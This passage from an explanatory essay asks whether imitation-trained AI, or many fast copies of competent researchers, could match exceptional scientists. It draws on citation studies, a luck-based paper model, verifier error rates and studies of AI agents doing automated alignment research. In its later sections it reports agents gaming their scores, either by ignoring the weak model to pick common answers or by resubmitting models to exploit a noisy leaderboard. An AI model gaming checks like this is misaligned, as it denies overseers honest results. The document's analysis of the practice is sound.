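Neither team reports testing whether its model can make a later discovery. Levine and colleagues propose targets, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but give no results.

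These models are probably too weak for a failure to mean much. Guessing would score about 25% on the science questions. The training text is also poor preparation for physics. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text, while papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. Its corpus is entirely in English, although much of the work Einstein built on was in German, French or Italian. Scanning errors also make old text harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software was 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%.

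A success would be hard to interpret because modern text leaks into the training data. The table's last row amounts to about nine leaked events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. This probably understates the leaks, since TypewriterLM could explain only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced its information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library dated the whole series by its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. Leaks also gave talkie information about Roosevelt's New Deal and the founding of the United Nations. If a single physics textbook slipped through in the same way, a model could pass a test of discovery by recalling the answer.

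The closest thing to Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is a programming test that Levine and colleagues gave to models trained on pre-1931 text, which supposedly contained nothing about digital computers. The models got a few short Python programs as examples, then 100 attempts at writing each new program. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but their performance improved slowly with size.

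All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function just by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests it had some idea of what it means to reverse an operation. But Byrnes's prediction is about concepts that depend on many other new concepts, which this test barely measures.

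A better test would give a stronger model of this kind a textbook on a subject that didn't exist before its cut-off, such as Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. Developers could then compare its answers to problems that go beyond the book with those of a copy trained on the book. Byrnes would probably be wrong about the need to change the weights if the two did equally well, but he would have a stronger case if only the trained copy could solve the problems.

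Tests on current models use recent papers instead. *InquiTree* (2026) gives AI agents research problems drawn from 30 papers, and reports that the agents do worse on papers published after their training data ends. However, some of the cut-off dates are estimates, the newer papers may also be harder, and the agents weren't trained by imitation alone.

### Imitating the way a person learns

Cole Wyeth, who hopes to make AI safe by having a program gradually learn to be a particular person, agrees that learning from the context window alone probably won't be enough. He proposes imitating how the person learns as well. Developers would train the program until its behaviour over long periods matched the person's, including how that behaviour changes with experience. While running, the program would update its own weights, or a sufficiently rich internal state, as it had learned to do from the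 person.

Byrnes asked whether such a method could apply to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. He wanted to know whether an imitator that learned from AlphaZero's whole history up to a rating of 2500 could keep improving to 3500 by itself. Wyeth agreed that current methods couldn't do this. He thought future ones could, if the imitator could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

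Byrnes also objected that the safety argument depends on the program being only a copy of a person, which it no longer is if developers add a separate method for continued learning. In his example, a program learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. Its developers then let it improve by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward, and it soon stops being kind. Wyeth replied that he didn't want a second objective of this kind, and that the program would learn only by imitating how the person learns.

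Copying years of learning would preserve more of the safety argument, but it requires evidence about how people change over many years. Each career is one example, so even 15,000 elite researchers would supply only 15,000 examples, most of them recorded only in finished papers. A faithful copy's values would also change in the ways people's values do. Wyeth himself thinks it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

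A more cautious option is to keep retraining the copy on what the real researcher does as she learns. The copy would then stay close to a living person whom developers could ask about its choices, but it could learn new ways of thinking only as fast as she did. If it ran at 100 times human speed and they updated it every month, it would do more than eight years of work between updates.

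## Can many fast copies of competent researchers replace a rare genius?

If developers can copy competent researchers but not exceptional ones, they could still run thousands of copies at high speed and hope that the copies together find what a genius would have found. Whether that could work depends partly on how much science needs its best people, which scholars have disputed for about a century.

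### Does science depend on its stars?

Around 1930, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation quoted in The Spectator, 1972). The claim that leading scientists build on the work of many ordinary ones became known as the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that leading scientists mostly build on one another's work.

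The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's claim by checking whose work physicists cite. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), they reported that even minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists, and concluded that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. The Coles claimed only that the data allowed them to question Ortega's idea, though The Spectator wrote that they had "demolished" it.

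Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. They sorted these papers and their references by citation count. In all four broad fields, the most-cited 1% of papers cited other top-1% papers more often than less-cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

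Authors who cite papers because they are already famous could produce the same pattern. So the team repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often they would be cited. The results barely changed, although the citing authors could still have known that a new paper came from a famous laboratory.

Top papers cite plenty of medium-impact work, and Bornmann and colleagues say nobody knows whether those papers would have been possible without it. Authors also copy citations from one another, and Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found signs of this in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis.

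A more basic problem is that citations show whose work scientists used, but not whether someone else could have done it. For better evidence, economists have studied what happens after a leading scientist dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and didn't recover.

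The effect on the rest of the field was the opposite. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' subfields with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. By the fifth year, the increase was large enough to offset the decline. The increase was concentrated in influential work, with about 38% more papers in the most-cited 1%.

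These subfields didn't stall without their stars, but the newcomers could use the discoveries the stars had already published. The stars in the sample also came from roughly the top 5% of life scientists, most of whom would fall well short of the elite level. And the newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on research that the subfields hadn't been using. Thousands of copies of a few similar people would bring much less variety.

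Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a luminary. Hardly any of the 452 scientists who died had controlled grants or journals, and outsiders' work grew mainly in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Some of a star's apparent importance may therefore come from discouraging people who would otherwise have done good work. A thousand copies of one luminary might discourage them even more.

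### How many ordinary papers match a great one?

In the $Q$-model, a paper's impact is its author's personal factor multiplied by luck. On a logarithmic scale, a star's papers and a median researcher's papers therefore have the same spread, but the star's are centred higher. If the gap is $d$ standard deviations of luck, the chance that one of the median researcher's papers beats the star's typical paper is

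$$p = 1-\Phi(d)$$

where $\Phi(d)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $d$. The table also shows how many independent papers it takes for a 95% chance that at least one beats the star's typical paper.

| Gap, in standard deviations of luck | Median papers that beat the star's typical one | Papers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | about 130 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | about 2,200 |
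| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 95,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 10 million |

The gap is quite small among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied. If a physicist's $Q$ is three standard deviations above the median, their typical paper is only about 1.4 standard deviations of luck above the median physicist's typical paper, so about one in 13 of the median physicist's papers beats it.

A developer would care more about matching the star's best paper than an average one. If the star writes 200 papers, the best is usually 2.7 standard deviations above the star's average, and only about one in 54,000 papers by a median researcher beats that. A large enough group could still write one. If a person writes five papers a year, 1,000 copies running at ten times human speed would write 50,000 a year.

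That calculation assumes that the fitted curve holds far beyond the data and that each paper's luck is independent of the others. Luck is unlikely to be independent across copies of one model, because they tend to have the same ideas. Suppose the gap is three standard deviations and the copies share half of the variance in luck on any given problem. When their shared luck is average, only about one paper in 90,000 beats the star's typical paper, compared with one in 740 if luck were independent.

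No number of copies is enough if each copy has no chance of having the necessary idea, for instance because the idea depends on a concept none of them can form. A chance of one in a trillion would be almost as bad, and citation data can't rule out either possibility.

### Someone has to recognise the good paper

A group that produces 54,000 papers to get one great one also needs a way to find it. If the verifier always accepts a good paper but mistakenly accepts a share $f$ of the others, then the share of accepted papers that are good is

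$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With a perfect verifier, $f$ is zero and more attempts can only help. If one paper in 740 is good and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, about 12% of the accepted papers are good. Producing more papers doesn't improve that percentage, because it adds good and bad papers in the same proportions. For 90% of the accepted papers to be good, the verifier would have to wrongly accept no more than about one bad paper in 6,700.

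A program that checks formal proofs can meet that standard, at least when judging whether a proof is correct. Human reviewers can't. For example, a journal rejected the first article on the TEA laser. If copies review one another's papers, the reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the writers.

The developer could ask a real elite researcher to judge the papers. But at ten minutes each, reading 54,000 papers would take 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Cheaper reviewers could reject most of the papers first, but they might also reject the great one.

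### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could surpass ours. It could think as people do but much faster, combine many minds, or think better than any person. Running many fast copies of a competent researcher provides only the first two. Bostrom expects large groups to be strongest at problems that are easy to divide into parts.

The writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. The gap between competent and exceptional researchers is presumably much smaller than the gap between dogs and humans. Competent researchers can usually understand a great result once someone has explained it, and they often extend it. This suggests that they can form the necessary concepts, but it doesn't show that they would have found them unaided.

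Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. Economists who study growth often describe this with

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is less than one. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, 1,000 copies make progress 178 times as fast as one. If it is 0.5, they are only 32 times as fast. Copies of one model probably have a lower $\lambda$ than people with different training.

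Speed avoids this duplication, since a fast copy can build on its own earlier results. But it doesn't make experiments any faster. If a fraction $s$ of a project is waiting for experiments, thinking $k$ times as fast speeds up the whole project by

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

If a researcher spends a fifth of a project waiting, a copy that thinks 100 times as fast will finish it less than five times as fast. Mathematicians would gain much more from speed than biologists who must wait for cells to grow.

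### Groups against exceptional individuals

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. He won after 62 moves and about four months. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, partly because a few strong young players recommended moves and volunteers analysed the positions together online.

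The Polymath projects tested groups on real research. Within weeks, the first one found the new proof in combinatorics that Timothy Gowers had asked for. A later project shows more clearly how a group can build on an individual's discovery. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. A Polymath group refined his argument and cut the figure to 4,680. Later that year, James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, lowered it to 600 with a different method. Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered it to 246.

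The group was extremely good at improving an existing method, and it could divide that work among many people. But the two methods behind the largest advances came from individuals. The group also included Terence Tao, who independently found a method similar to Maynard's. A group of median mathematicians might have made much less progress, even with Zhang's proof to work from.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

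AI systems now allow larger tests of whether numbers can make up for ability. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of nine AI agents working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem resembles that of people supervising machines more capable than themselves. The agents tried to maximise

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}}-S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{best}}-S_{\text{weak}}}$$

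where $S_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, $S_{\text{trained}}$ is the strong model's after learning from the weak one, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the strong model's after training on correct answers.

Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had its own workspace, proposed methods, ran experiments and shared its results and code with the others. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, including the computing power for training.

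When all nine agents started without any particular direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and made far less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans. Each agent in the more successful team had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which adding copies helps less when they tend to succeed or fail together.

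Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. If experiments are cheap enough, agents could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found by choosing well.

But the comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and check their scores on the test data any number of times. Some of the agents' ideas did work on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a programming task. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming performance worse. One of the leading methods was also tried in the training system for Anthropic's commercial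 models, where the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also found ways to cheat. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the strong model always choose that answer, ignoring the weak model. The researchers caught and disqualified such attempts, but a larger group of agents would produce more cheating for them to catch.

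Chen and colleagues ran a broader experiment in August 2026, with human experts for comparison. For each of ten safety failures, such as deceiving or flattering users, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the failure out of a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor, and a shared leaderboard ranked the results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

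The human comparison came from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

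However, the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents could also pick the best of about 150 methods, whereas people had proposed only about four ideas per failure. Even if the scores of human and AI ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Because of these differences, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also say that the participants may not represent the strongest researchers. If the 28 participants were typical of the field, the chance that any of them was at the elite level would be about 3%.

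Still, the agents' low cost does give them an advantage in numbers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this leaves out the computing power for training. If someone has already built a reliable test, a developer can afford to generate many ideas and keep the best.

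The score has to be reliable, however. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and two-thirds of those involved resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Most of these attempts achieved little, but they show how a group can score higher on a noisy verifier by trying more often, without having better ideas.

### AI researchers without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions from two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data differs from its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors graded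 the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The authors rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented computers. They had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

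| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Improve scores on safety tests | Answer an open research question |
| Main comparison | About 150 methods per problem | One paper per question |
| Who or what judged the work | Automatic tests | The original authors |
| Result | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | Both papers rejected |

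More time would probably not have helped much, because the agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered their approach. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it. If so, developers could use such reviewers to select good work or train better agents. But the reviewers' final verdicts can't show this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdict.

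Two rejections can't show how often such agents would succeed, since even an agent that succeeded half the time would have a one in four chance of failing twice. The researchers who judged the papers also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach. The consistent mistakes are stronger evidence. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of them when it tried one of the questions with different software.

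Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether hundreds of agents would do better. If one run in 100 produced an acceptable paper, it would take about 300 runs to be fairly sure of getting one, which would cost $900,000 at the full model budget. Someone with the original authors' expertise would then have to read 300 papers to find it. If every agent abandons ambitious ideas too early, the success rate could be far lower, and most of the extra runs would repeat the same mistake.

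None of these agents learned by imitation alone, so their results are better evidence of what many copies can achieve than of how capable a pure imitator would be. An imitator would probably succeed less often per attempt, but its attempts might be more varied, like those of AlphaGo's imitation network. A large group of imitators could benefit from that variety on problems where a verifier can pick out the best attempt.
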